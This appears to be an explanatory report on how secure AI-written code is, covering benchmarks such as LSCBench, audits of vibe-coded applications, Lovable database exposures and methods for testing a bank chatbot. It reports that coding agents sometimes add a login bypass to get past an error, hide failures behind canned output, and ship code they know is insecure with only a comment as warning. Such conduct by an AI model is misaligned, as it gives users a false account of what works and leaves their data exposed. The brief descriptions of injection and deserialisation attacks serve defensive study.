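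One of the two security-minded instructions was rather weak. It reminded the model to write "production code" and turn off debugging, but did not use the word "secure". The other told the model that the code would undergo a security scan and asked for secure code. Many of the tasks also contained phrases such as "ensure input is properly sanitized", so those prompts were not naive about security.

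To improve the instructions, Einstein and colleagues needed many more tasks that models tended to get wrong. They had a model reword each task repeatedly and compared the failure rate of the new version, $p(x')$, with that of the old one, $p(x)$. The chance of keeping the new version was

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right) .$$

A reworded task always replaced the original if it failed more often, and replaced it half the time if it failed half as often. Accepting some rewordings that failed less often kept the collection from filling up with near-copies of the worst tasks. This process produced 80,000 tasks. A second program then tested instructions on them, showed a language model what Semgrep had flagged, and had it revise the instructions.

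The best instructions reduced flaws by up to 48% on new tasks, and the code passed functional tests about as often as before. A 48% reduction would take a model that started at 23% down to about 12%. The instructions did not help with missing login checks, perhaps because these checks depend on the design of the whole application.

This is a substantial improvement, but Semgrep both guided the revisions and measured the result. A model could have partly learned to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises while leaving other flaws in place. A second scanner, or people reading a sample of the code, could show how much of the reduction was real.

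### False alarms and missed flaws

Scanner errors can distort estimates of how often generated code is insecure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human reviewers on 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers found the weakness under test in 39% of the programs. Semgrep flagged a similar share, 40%, though not necessarily the same programs, and CodeQL flagged 20%.

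The published precision and recall give the approximate numbers behind those percentages.

| Result | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs flagged | 230 | 140 |
| Flawed programs missed | 190 | 280 |
| Sound programs flagged | 210 | 70 |

Semgrep's total was right only because its false alarms roughly equalled the flaws it missed. A study that used Semgrep could report an accurate overall rate and still be wrong about which programs, or even which models, were insecure.

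These tools rarely detect some flaws. Blain and Noiseux ran six standard tools on 90 programs in which their own checker had found a flaw and calculated an input that would trigger it. The tools caught two of these flaws. In most of the 90 programs, a multiplication gives a number too large for the computer to store, so the program reserves too little memory. Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the checker, so they have an interest in this comparison, but six of the seven flaws they tried to exploit caused real failures.

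Veracode's scanner was not in either comparison. The company says it picked four weaknesses its scanner detects very accurately and so did not need to review the results by hand. That may be true, but Veracode sells the scanner and could have published a hand-checked sample.

A model may also score better on a security scan because its code does less. For example, code that never runs the requested query cannot have SQL injection. Veracode found such cases to be extremely rare in its sample, but they might help to explain why StarCoder2, a small model, scored 62.8% in Flood's study while GPT-5.4 scored 59.5%. Flood's study also gives two different overall averages, 58.9% and 58.1%, so small gaps in its ranking deserve little weight.

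### From test tasks to ordinary code

Veracode's results don't support The Next Web's report that AI leaves a security hole in nearly half of the code it writes. Every task Veracode tested could be done in a secure or an insecure way, but most everyday coding tasks, such as writing a function that sorts a list of names, offer no such choice. If one task in five did, and models got 44% of those wrong, about 9% of all tasks would end with a security flaw.

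The few measurements of ordinary code are closer to that invented figure than to 44%. Einstein and colleagues examined 203 tasks from real sessions with coding agents and found that 22 (11%) had introduced at least one new problem that Semgrep could detect. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, which found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. A rate of one in ten is still serious, because a large application contains hundreds of files and an attacker may need only one flaw.

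Veracode also tested models outside finished products. In Flood's study, GPT-5.4 scored 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, 19 points more than on its own, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained 7.5 points inside Claude Code. The app can matter more than the choice of model, so testing the model alone may overstate the risk to the app's users.

### Comparison with human programmers

None of these figures shows whether AI writes less secure code than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that security benchmarks typically include no human solutions to the same tasks.

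*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI code using 8,918 C++ solutions to programming-contest problems. People wrote 1,695 of them, and three freely downloadable models wrote the rest. The results depended on the method of checking. One static analysis tool flagged similar shares of human and AI programs, and another flagged the human ones more often. When the researchers ran the programs with tools that detect memory and arithmetic errors, 9.3% of the AI programs failed, compared with 2.6% of the human ones.

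After adjustment for length and test results, the odds of such an error were 2.15 times as high for AI code as for human code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). Given the human rate of 2.6%, the AI rate would be about 5.4%. A third method, which searches mathematically for inputs that break a program, showed lower odds of a flaw in AI code, but it was conclusive for only 40% of the programs. The contest's judges had already accepted the human solutions, which probably removed some faulty ones, and contest problems involve few of the web flaws that Veracode tests for.

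Studies of broader collections of code don't settle the question either. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI code. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample from real projects, but we can't tell from this whose code is more secure unless we also know how much of the code people wrote. If AI had written 10% of the code and introduced 20% of the flaws, its code would have 2.25 times as many flaws per line as human code.

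Veracode could test more directly whether the models or the single-function format cause the low pass rate by giving its 80 tasks to professional programmers, again without mentioning security. If the programmers also passed only about 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks, the format would be a more likely cause than the models.

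## Coding agents that build whole features and applications

Veracode's tests gave each model a single function, often without showing where its input came from. A coding agent works over many steps, so it can read the rest of the project before writing code and test the code afterwards. It should therefore be able to avoid some mistakes that a model completing a single function cannot.

Agents also get less supervision. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, trace the term "vibe coding" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who introduced it in February 2025 to describe accepting AI-written code with little inspection. The term now covers most programming done by conversing with an AI, including by people who cannot read code. With the most independent agents, the user approves only the finished application, often just by trying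 it out.

### How LSCBench works

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents write secure code when nobody mentions security. Its benchmark, LSCBench, starts from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 come from public vulnerability records, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, Wu and colleagues removed code from the project in three ways, which gave 450 tasks.

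| Task | What the agent has to write | Median length of the original code |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The functions that contained the vulnerability | 94 lines |
| File | The whole files that contained it | 480 lines |
| Repository | A large part of the project, or all of it if the project is small | 2,480 lines |

In one project, a service connects storage devices to a server by running a system command. The specification lists the parts of the command, such as the source and target paths, but not how to run it. If the agent's code joins the parts into one line of text for the server to interpret, a user can add a second command to a path and the server will run it. Passing the parts as a list prevents this attack, which is called command injection. In the File version of the task, four of the six agents used a list. The agent running Claude Fable 5 wrote that it did so to prevent injection,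 which the specification never mentioned.

An AI agent wrote the specifications without seeing how the original developers had fixed the vulnerability. A second agent and five experts then removed anything that revealed the fix or required the vulnerability. The final specifications are more detailed than most naive prompts, at about 250 lines for a Function task, but give no security guidance.

Each task has hidden functional tests and hidden security tests. The security tests attack the running program, for example by storing a path with an extra command and checking whether the command runs. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite many of the tests they inherited, because some only searched the source code for certain text, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment. They kept a task only if the original vulnerable code and the fixed code both passed the functional tests, and only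 the fixed code passed the security tests.

The agents worked without internet access or human help and had one attempt at each task.

### Working code and secure code

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
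| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

GPT-5.6-Sol produced 401 working solutions to the 450 tasks, and 111 of them also passed the security tests. The share of its working solutions that were vulnerable is therefore

$$\frac{401 - 111}{401} = \frac{290}{401} \approx 72\% .$$

Almost three in four solutions that passed the functional tests contained a known vulnerability. Another benchmark, SusVibes, shows a similar gap between functionality and security. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the 186 Python tasks in SusVibes and the security tests on 28.49%.

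The six models tested on LSCBench tended to fail on the same tasks. If they had failed independently at their own rates, about 107 tasks would have had no secure solution from any model, but the actual number was 252. A second agent from another company would therefore often repeat the first one's failure. It would still help sometimes, since the six models together solved 198 tasks securely and the best single model solved 113, but the user would need a way to tell which solution was secure.

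Claude Fable 5 secured all three versions of a task for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities, and Kimi-K3 did so for only three. Wu and colleagues conclude that success with one version rarely carries over to the other two. That fits Kimi-K3 better than Claude Fable 5, since almost half of Claude Fable 5's secure solutions (54 of 113) were for vulnerabilities where it secured all three versions.

Agents produced fewer working solutions on larger tasks, but not fewer secure ones. GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions were both functional and secure on 20.0% of Function tasks and 30.7% of Repository tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a small gap, the surrounding code leads it to recreate the original, flawed version, whereas an agent writing a whole module chooses its own design. Their experts also found that GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code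 from memory, including the vulnerability. Agents might do better or worse on an application with no public predecessor to copy.

### An import feature that passed every functional test

One File task came from a Java application that can export and import its settings as a ZIP archive. The archive contains files in YAML, a text format in which a setting might read `timeout: 30`. The specification requires the program to turn each file into names and values but leaves the method to the agent.

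Kimi-K3 read the specification and 11 other files, then wrote a 207-line replacement that reads the settings like this:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)
```

If an uploaded file contains the tag `!!java.io.FileWriter`, this library's default YAML reader creates a Java object of that type, which can create a file on the server. Anyone who can upload an archive can therefore make the server run operations unrelated to reading settings. The library also has a restricted reader, `SafeConstructor`, which rejects such tags.

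Kimi-K3 tested its work thoroughly. It corrected a first version that would have treated a damaged archive as a successful import of zero settings, and it expanded its own test to 33 checks. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, which uploaded archives with malicious tags. Three of the archives created files on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an outside address.

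Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the restricted reader and passed both sets of tests. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile. More checks like Kimi-K3's would not have exposed the flaw, because none of the 33 used a malicious file.

### Local checks and unstated rules

The agents' success depended strongly on the type of weakness. The table combines the results of all six models.

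| Weakness | What secure code has to do | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory that holds the data | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Keep file operations inside permitted folders | 24.3% |
| Injection | Stop a user's text from running as code or commands | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Refuse to build dangerous objects from uploaded data | 19.0% |
| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
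| Input validation and limits | Reject unsuitable or excessive input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch things the user should not reach | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Withhold private data | 0.7% |

The last two rates correspond to three successes in 126 attempts and one in 144. Wu and colleagues explain that agents often add local checks that are part of writing good code, even without being asked. They rarely follow a policy that nobody stated, such as which data a reply may reveal, because that requires thinking about how people will use and attack the finished program.

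In one task, code for an image library had to follow a list of references that a malformed file might leave empty. Five of the six models wrote code that stopped when the list was empty, a check that a careful programmer would include in any loop.

In LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the server fetches content from an address the user supplies. An address beginning with `file://` makes the server read its own disk. The original developers' fix adds one check that the file is inside the models folder. All six agents left out this check, so a user could read files such as the server's list of accounts.

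The third task came from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agents had to write a short section of its settings that includes a password. All six copied the style of the neighbouring sections, so the password appeared in reports that syft's users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked that the section appeared in the report and described this as the intended result.

The explanation is plausible, and the same types of weakness ranked highest and lowest for every model. But some of these tasks may not test an agent's judgement fairly. According to the syft specification, the section containing the password appears in the reports, and an agent could reasonably take this as an instruction to print everything in that section. Wu and colleagues showed that a secure solution could meet each specification, but not that a careful programmer with the same documents would have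 thought of it. If the project doesn't contain enough information to work out the necessary rule, a more capable model won't solve the problem, and someone will have to state the rule.

The ranking of weaknesses also depends on the benchmark. The models Veracode tested did far better on SQL injection than on cross-site scripting. In LSCBench, the joint rate was 19.4% for SQL injection and 31.5% for cross-site scripting. Each figure is based on fewer than ten vulnerabilities, but selection is a likely reason for the reversal. Parameterised queries already prevent most SQL injection, so the cases left in real projects may be ones where they don't work, such as a query that sorts by a user-supplied column name. A team deciding what to review should therefore not rely on the ranking from one benchmark.

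### One added sentence

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code to be "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence reduced the vulnerable share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions from 72% to about 47%, while the model's functional pass rate fell only slightly, from 89.1% to 87.6%. This is a much clearer benefit than most of the single-function studies found. Many of the original failures did not come from a lack of knowledge, because the sentence gave the model no information about security.

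Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack knowledge about the vulnerabilities that remained. But information exposure and server-side request forgery, which stayed near the bottom, may have persisted because the agents were not given specific rules. A general request for security does not specify, for example, that the server may read only one folder. A third set of runs could test this by stating each rule. If agents then wrote secure code, the missing rule would have been the problem.

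### Hard cases and ordinary code

LSCBench's rates are not estimates of how much AI-written code is insecure. Every task replaces code that had a serious vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues preferred difficult ones. They ranked the public vulnerabilities by

$$D = \frac{1}{3}\left(p_{\text{files}} + p_{\text{lines}} + p_{\text{size}}\right),$$

where the three terms are percentile ranks for the number of files the fix touched, the number of lines it changed and the size of the project. A vulnerability at the 90th, 80th and 70th percentiles would score 0.8. They then took the highest scores in each language while covering every type of weakness. Most everyday code contains no such trap, a limit that Veracode's tasks share.

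The rates could also be too favourable. Each security test checks for one known vulnerability, so a solution that passes may contain others. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that a failed security test proves that a vulnerability exists, but that no set of tests can cover every malicious input.

Comparing the agents with the original developers would be unfair for the opposite reason. The developers would score 0%, because Wu and colleagues chose only code in which the developers had made a mistake. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues aim for a fairer comparison by recreating the moments when developers introduced 105 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The agent gets a similar starting point, but every task is still one that a developer got wrong. A direct comparison would need programmers who had never seen the projects.

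### Vulnerabilities in 200 live applications

For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 finished applications from the code-sharing site GitHub. People had built them with Claude Code or with Lovable, a website that turns descriptions into working applications, and AI had written at least 90% of the code in each. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of the web applications that were online.

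Two AI agents examined every application twice, each time with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent and two of the researchers checked whether each could be exploited, which reduced the total to 1,186. Two outside researchers then audited 20 applications without seeing these results and found nothing that the process had missed.

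Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those 182 was six. Deng and colleagues rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. Faulty access control was the most widespread type, affecting 64% of the applications. The researchers also read the code and its history to work out how each vulnerability had arisen.

| Cause | Share | Example |
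|---|---|---|
| Security rule that nobody stated | 55.5% | The program puts outside text on a page without making it safe |
| Design meant for a demonstration | 14.7% | The browser stores access tokens in an easily reversed code |
| Protection added to only part of the application | 9.3% | New routes require a key, but 11 older ones do not |
| Repair that weakened security | 8.4% | The agent adds a login bypass to get around an error |
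| Step left to the user | 6.1% | The user publishes database backups along with the code |
| Forgotten task | 4.2% | A note says to add a password check later, and nobody does |
| Invented technical detail | 1.1% | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist |
| Insecure instruction | 0.8% | The user's guide asks for a secret key to be hidden with a simple cipher |

The largest category supports Wu and colleagues' explanation, but the category is broad. It includes both basic precautions, such as not storing passwords in readable form, and policies specific to one application. Another 22% of the vulnerabilities came from incomplete changes, insecure repairs and forgotten tasks. These problems arise as an application develops over days or weeks, so a benchmark made up of single, separate tasks would mostly miss them.

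Deng and colleagues did not audit applications that people had written themselves, so there is no human rate to compare with the 91% figure. A search this thorough might find vulnerabilities in many of those applications too. The sample is also limited to open-source projects and two tools. But the researchers checked the vulnerabilities on live websites, which answers one objection to LSCBench, that its traps might seldom occur in practice.

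### Which requests brought the vulnerabilities back

Deng and colleagues also took 70 of these vulnerabilities, restored each project to its earlier state and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each of eight set-ups three times per vulnerability, for 1,680 runs.

| Set-up | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| Short request to GPT-5.6-Terra | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
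| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

An agent had already made each of these mistakes once, and by chance some would not recur. The 25.7% in the first row therefore does not show that agents have improved since people built the applications. Comparisons between the rows are more informative. Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, even though the prompt did not mention security, whereas asking for a review had little effect.

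The detailed request led to considerably less secure code. Deng and colleagues concluded from records of the agents' work that technical instructions led the agents to follow the request literally and use less of their own judgement. If that is right, LSCBench's long specifications may have contributed to its high vulnerability rates, and users could sometimes get safer code by writing shorter requests.

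In 90 of the 434 runs in which a vulnerability returned, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. A user who only tries out the application would probably never read the comment.

### Databases open to every visitor

Some of the best-documented incidents involve Lovable and Supabase, a database service that applications built with Lovable usually rely on. As Highload's *Темний бік вайб-кодування* explains, the page in the visitor's browser contacts such a database directly, using a key embedded in the page. Because every visitor receives this key, the database needs rules that determine which records each visitor may read. Without these rules, a restaurant's customers can still see their own orders, but a stranger can see everyone's.

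Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck* reports that Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, noticed a vulnerability in one website built with Lovable in March 2025. Two months later, a study found that 170 of 1,645 Lovable applications let anyone read personal information, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

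The problem was still widespread in November 2026. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the German security firm Crissy Field scanned 159,041 Lovable projects. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned records without a login. Some of those records may have been harmless, such as restaurant menus. The 7,403 sites with readable email addresses are a better indication of exposed personal data. One service provider's database contained more than 1,000 passport records, and a forum exposed over 200,000 chat messages.

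Lovable replied that this was a known configuration problem across the industry. Cybernews also cites the security company UpGuard, which examined about 300,000 domains that appeared to use Supabase and found 16,326 databases with readable tables. That is roughly 5%, far below the 71% for Lovable. The two firms may have counted differently, but the gap is large enough to raise doubt that Lovable's applications are typical.

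Other incidents had related causes:

- TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* describes an education application that Lovable had showcased. Its access check was the wrong way round, so it blocked logged-in users and admitted everyone else. According to The Next Web, the application exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts.
- wiwi (2026), in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, recounts the case of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder wrote none of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database, which held 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses.
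- Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other files from four platforms, about 5,000 of them with sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made new applications public unless the user changed a setting.

Accounts of the Red Access research differ, so any error rate calculated from the figures would depend on which account is right. Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*, which relies on a report in Wired, says that 5,000 applications had almost no security and that 40% exposed sensitive data.

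The platforms mostly held their users responsible. Lovable told Wired that it provides the tools to build securely and that an application's creator decides how to configure it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that some users had published applications that should have been private, and that one click would change the setting. Dor Zvi of Red Access objected that his mother uses Lovable and he would not expect her to think about access rules.

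Zvi's objection is stronger, because the platforms advertise to people who can't program and are unlikely to notice a missing database rule. Even visible features can mislead them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five AI tools and found that the agents often hid errors. In one journal application, the AI summary button never reached the AI service, and the page displayed a stock sentence about having had a good day. Each user would have to learn about access rules separately, whereas a platform could make every new database private by default. Lovable offers a free security scan before publication, but users can ignore its recommendations.

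### Training agents to write secure code

*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether training could make agents write more secure code without being specifically asked to. It first compared GPT-5.6 Sol's secure and vulnerable solutions on SusVibes, counting only those that worked. When a solution was secure, the agent had more often planned for the relevant risk, written a protection against it and tested that protection. The correlation with security was 0.469 for writing the protection, 0.285 for planning and 0.199 for testing.

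They then trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a less secure model, on four kinds of exercise: ordinary coding, coding with the risk named, identifying unstated security requirements, and writing security tests. After that, they tried two methods of further training. In one, the model attempted each task eight times and received a reward of 1 for code that passed both sets of tests, 0.5 for code that only worked, and −0.5 for code that failed both. Failing to produce a usable change earned even less. The method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

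$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

If six of eight attempts work but are vulnerable, and the other two are both working and secure, the mean reward is 0.625. The secure attempts score about +1.73 and the vulnerable ones about −0.58, so training makes secure code more likely. But if four attempts work but are vulnerable, and the other four fail both tests, the vulnerable ones score +1, so training makes vulnerable code more likely. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes producing secure code by itself.

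The second method gives the model hints about the vulnerability, then trains it to behave the same way without them. The model can learn from this method even when no attempt succeeds. For each test, the table shows which method more often produced code that was both working and secure. The last two rows include only types of weakness absent from the training.

| Test | Working, before and after | Working and secure, before and after | Vulnerable share of working code, before and after |
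|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBaxBench, new applications | 33.7% → 51.0% | 18.5% → 33.9% | 45% → 33% |
| PatchEval-Gen, existing projects | 58.3% → 60.0% | 13.3% → 15.3% | 77% → 74% |
| SusVibes, existing projects | 20.5% → 38.5% | 7.7% → 19.2% | 63% → 50% |
| BaxBench, new applications | 31.4% → 39.3% | 10.7% → 17.9% | 66% → 55% |

Training clearly helped on AutoBaxBench, although part of the gain came from the model producing more code that worked. On PatchEval-Gen, the improvement was two tasks in 100 and could be due to chance. The SusVibes result is more encouraging because the model became more secure on unfamiliar weaknesses, though half of its working solutions to those tasks were still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues trained only this model, so the gains might be smaller for agents that already perform better.

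Another option is to leave the model unchanged and attack its code before accepting it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes FALCON, which does this and returns any successful attack to the agent for repair, for up to five rounds. FALCON improved security with every model tested on SusVibes while mostly preserving functionality. However, the same model wrote the code and chose the attacks, so if it overlooked a security rule when writing the code, it might also fail to test for violations of that rule.

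## How to test for failures of this kind

FALCON's limit applies to every test, since a failure shows up only if one of the inputs triggers it and one of the checks detects it. Testers therefore have to choose inputs and checks with particular kinds of failure in mind. Suppose the bank with 12 fee rules plans to launch a chatbot that answers customers' questions about the fees and summarises them on request.

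### Kinds of user, question and source

Testers first list who will use the chatbot, what they will ask and which documents should supply the answers. For a bank's chatbot, the users might include long-standing customers, people comparing banks and people still learning English. Some will ask about standard charges, others about exceptions, and a few about mortgages, which the chatbot does not cover. The sources are the current fee table and perhaps last year's, if it is still on the website. Each realistic combination of user, question and source is a class to test.

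The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts in much the same way. Developers identify the common uses of an application, decide which risks apply to each use, and judge how serious those risks are. IMDA also advises them to set the acceptable failure rate before testing, so that they can't change it after seeing the results. At the same stage, the bank's testers should write down which facts each answer must contain.

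Most of the questions should be ordinary ones. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 publicly reported incidents with chatbots and similar products, and attributed only 15% of the failures it analysed to intentional abuse and 76% to flaws in the model. The bank still needs some hostile requests, such as an attempt to make the chatbot promise free transfers, but it should report those results separately, because a chatbot that resists every such attempt can still give customers the wrong fee.

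The testers also need questions the chatbot should decline and similar ones it should answer. If they check only whether it declines questions about mortgages, a chatbot that refuses everything will pass.

Finally, they vary the wording. *ReliabilityBench*, a 2024 test described in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), presents each question in 27 versions, so its 401 questions become 10,827 prompts. The bank could use fewer versions if they include the misspellings and broken sentences that customers type. For example, "whats the charge if i send money my sister poland" tests the exception for transfers abroad better than a sentence copied from the fee table.

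### How many questions to ask

If a class accounts for a share $w$ of all requests, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen requests include none from that class is

$$(1-w)^n .$$

If one type of request makes up 1% of all requests, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Even when the sample includes that type, it usually contains only one or two examples, which the system may happen to answer correctly.

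A system that passes every test may still fail in use. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of approximately $3/n$, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures.

| Random tests | Chance of missing a class with 1% of requests | Upper bound on the failure rate after no failures |
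|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These are sensible minimums for finding common failures, but a chatbot that answers 30 test questions about transfers correctly could still get almost one in ten such questions wrong overall.

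Detecting very rare failures takes far more tests, and IMDA underestimates how many. It states in a footnote to its guidance that roughly 10,000 prompts are enough to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63% chance of revealing such a failure. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,100 prompts.

Testers need far fewer questions to find failures in rare classes if they choose a fixed number from each class, a method called stratified sampling. If the bank has 20 classes and tests 60 questions from each, it needs 1,200 questions, and the upper bound on the failure rate for any class with no failures is about 5%. With random sampling, the bank would need about 6,000 questions to get 60 from a class that makes up 1% of requests.

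A stratified test over-represents rare classes, so its raw failure rate does not reflect what customers experience. If the chatbot always fails on that 1% class and never elsewhere, it fails 60 of the 1,200 questions, or 5%. To estimate the failure rate in use, the testers multiply each class's failure rate by its share of requests and add the results, which here gives 1%. Before launch, they have to estimate those shares, perhaps from searches on the bank's website and calls to its staff.

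Testers should publish the failure rate for each category as well as the total. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so an application could pass with 80 unsafe responses. If all 80 were in a category with 400 prompts, the failure rate there would be 20%. According to IMDA, Litmus's developers allow for this by investigating even a single failure in the most serious cases, whatever the overall score.

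### Repeats and similar questions

Asking the same question many times shows how consistently the chatbot answers it, but gives little information about other questions. Suppose the bank asks ten questions ten times each and gets 100 correct answers. If the chatbot always answers a given question the same way, the bank has evidence about ten questions, not 100. The upper bound on the share of questions the chatbot answers incorrectly is then about 26%, compared with 3% if it had answered 100 different questions correctly.

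In practice, repeats fall somewhere between these extremes. With $m$ tries per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between tries, $n$ answers contain roughly as much information about the overall rate as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the bank's 100 answers are worth about 18. A limited budget therefore goes further on new questions than on repeats, except where a class is small enough to test completely. The fee table has only 12 rules, so testers who ask about all 12 don't need to generalise to others, and can spend the rest of their budget on rewordings and repeats.

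When repeating every test would cost too much, IMDA suggests repeating a targeted subset, such as prompts that gave borderline results. The bank should also repeat some randomly chosen questions that passed. A question that fails one time in five has an 80% chance of passing the first run, and it would then not be tested again if the testers repeated only borderline results.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a prompt only once can miss failures. The paper's test, made for Google, has 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four closely related tasks. One prompt is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. They scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to be right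 across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

The errors seem to have clustered in certain families. If a model had a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, independently of the others, and had to answer four variants twice each, it would pass 78% of families, and fewer if it had to answer more than twice. The five models passed more than that, which suggests that a minority of families caused most of their failures. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers accounted for this dependence by resampling whole families, not single prompts, when they calculated their margins of error.

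The 86% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a chatbot that handles only text might do considerably better. Rates will also change quickly. According to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, leading models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months. The method will probably stay useful longer than the scores. The bank could copy it by writing four versions of every question and counting a pass only when the chatbot answers all of them correctly each time.

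IMDA suggests lowering the randomness of the model's output when results vary a lot. This should make the chatbot more consistent, but it could also turn an occasional wrong answer into one the chatbot gives every time, so the bank would have to rerun the whole test afterwards.

### The finished product and its parts

Testing the finished product means using the same page, instructions, search and filters that customers will use. IMDA calls this output testing and recommends combining it with component testing, which examines the parts separately. If output testing shows that customers would get the wrong fee, component testing can help explain why.

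The bank's testers record the passages the search fetched for every question so that they can find out which part of the system caused a wrong answer. They should do this even when the answer is correct, because the model may have answered from memory after the search fetched the wrong page. The answer would then become wrong as soon as the bank changed the fee.

Testers can also remove a document on purpose and check whether the model still tries to answer. KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency, does this with one piece of information at a time. The bank could remove the rule on large transfers abroad, then ask what a £2,000 transfer costs. The chatbot should reply that it has no information on this, not that the transfer is free. Before launch, this kind of test might have revealed failures like MyCity's answer that the city had no rule on cash.

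### Required facts and attacks

To test the fee summary for omissions, the testers check whether it includes each of the 12 rules. IMDA calls recall "completeness" and calculates it by dividing the number of accurate claims in the output by the number of claims in the expected output. This works only if the testers count each expected claim once. If they count every true statement, a summary with nine of the 12 rules and three accurate sentences about opening hours scores 12 out of 12.

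When there is no expected summary to compare against, IMDA suggests using a tool that extracts key phrases from the source, such as the names of people, organisations and places. The tool turns these into questions and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary alone. This could work for a news article, but the fee table's exceptions are amounts and conditions, which the tool might not extract. A person at the bank would still have to mark the facts customers need.

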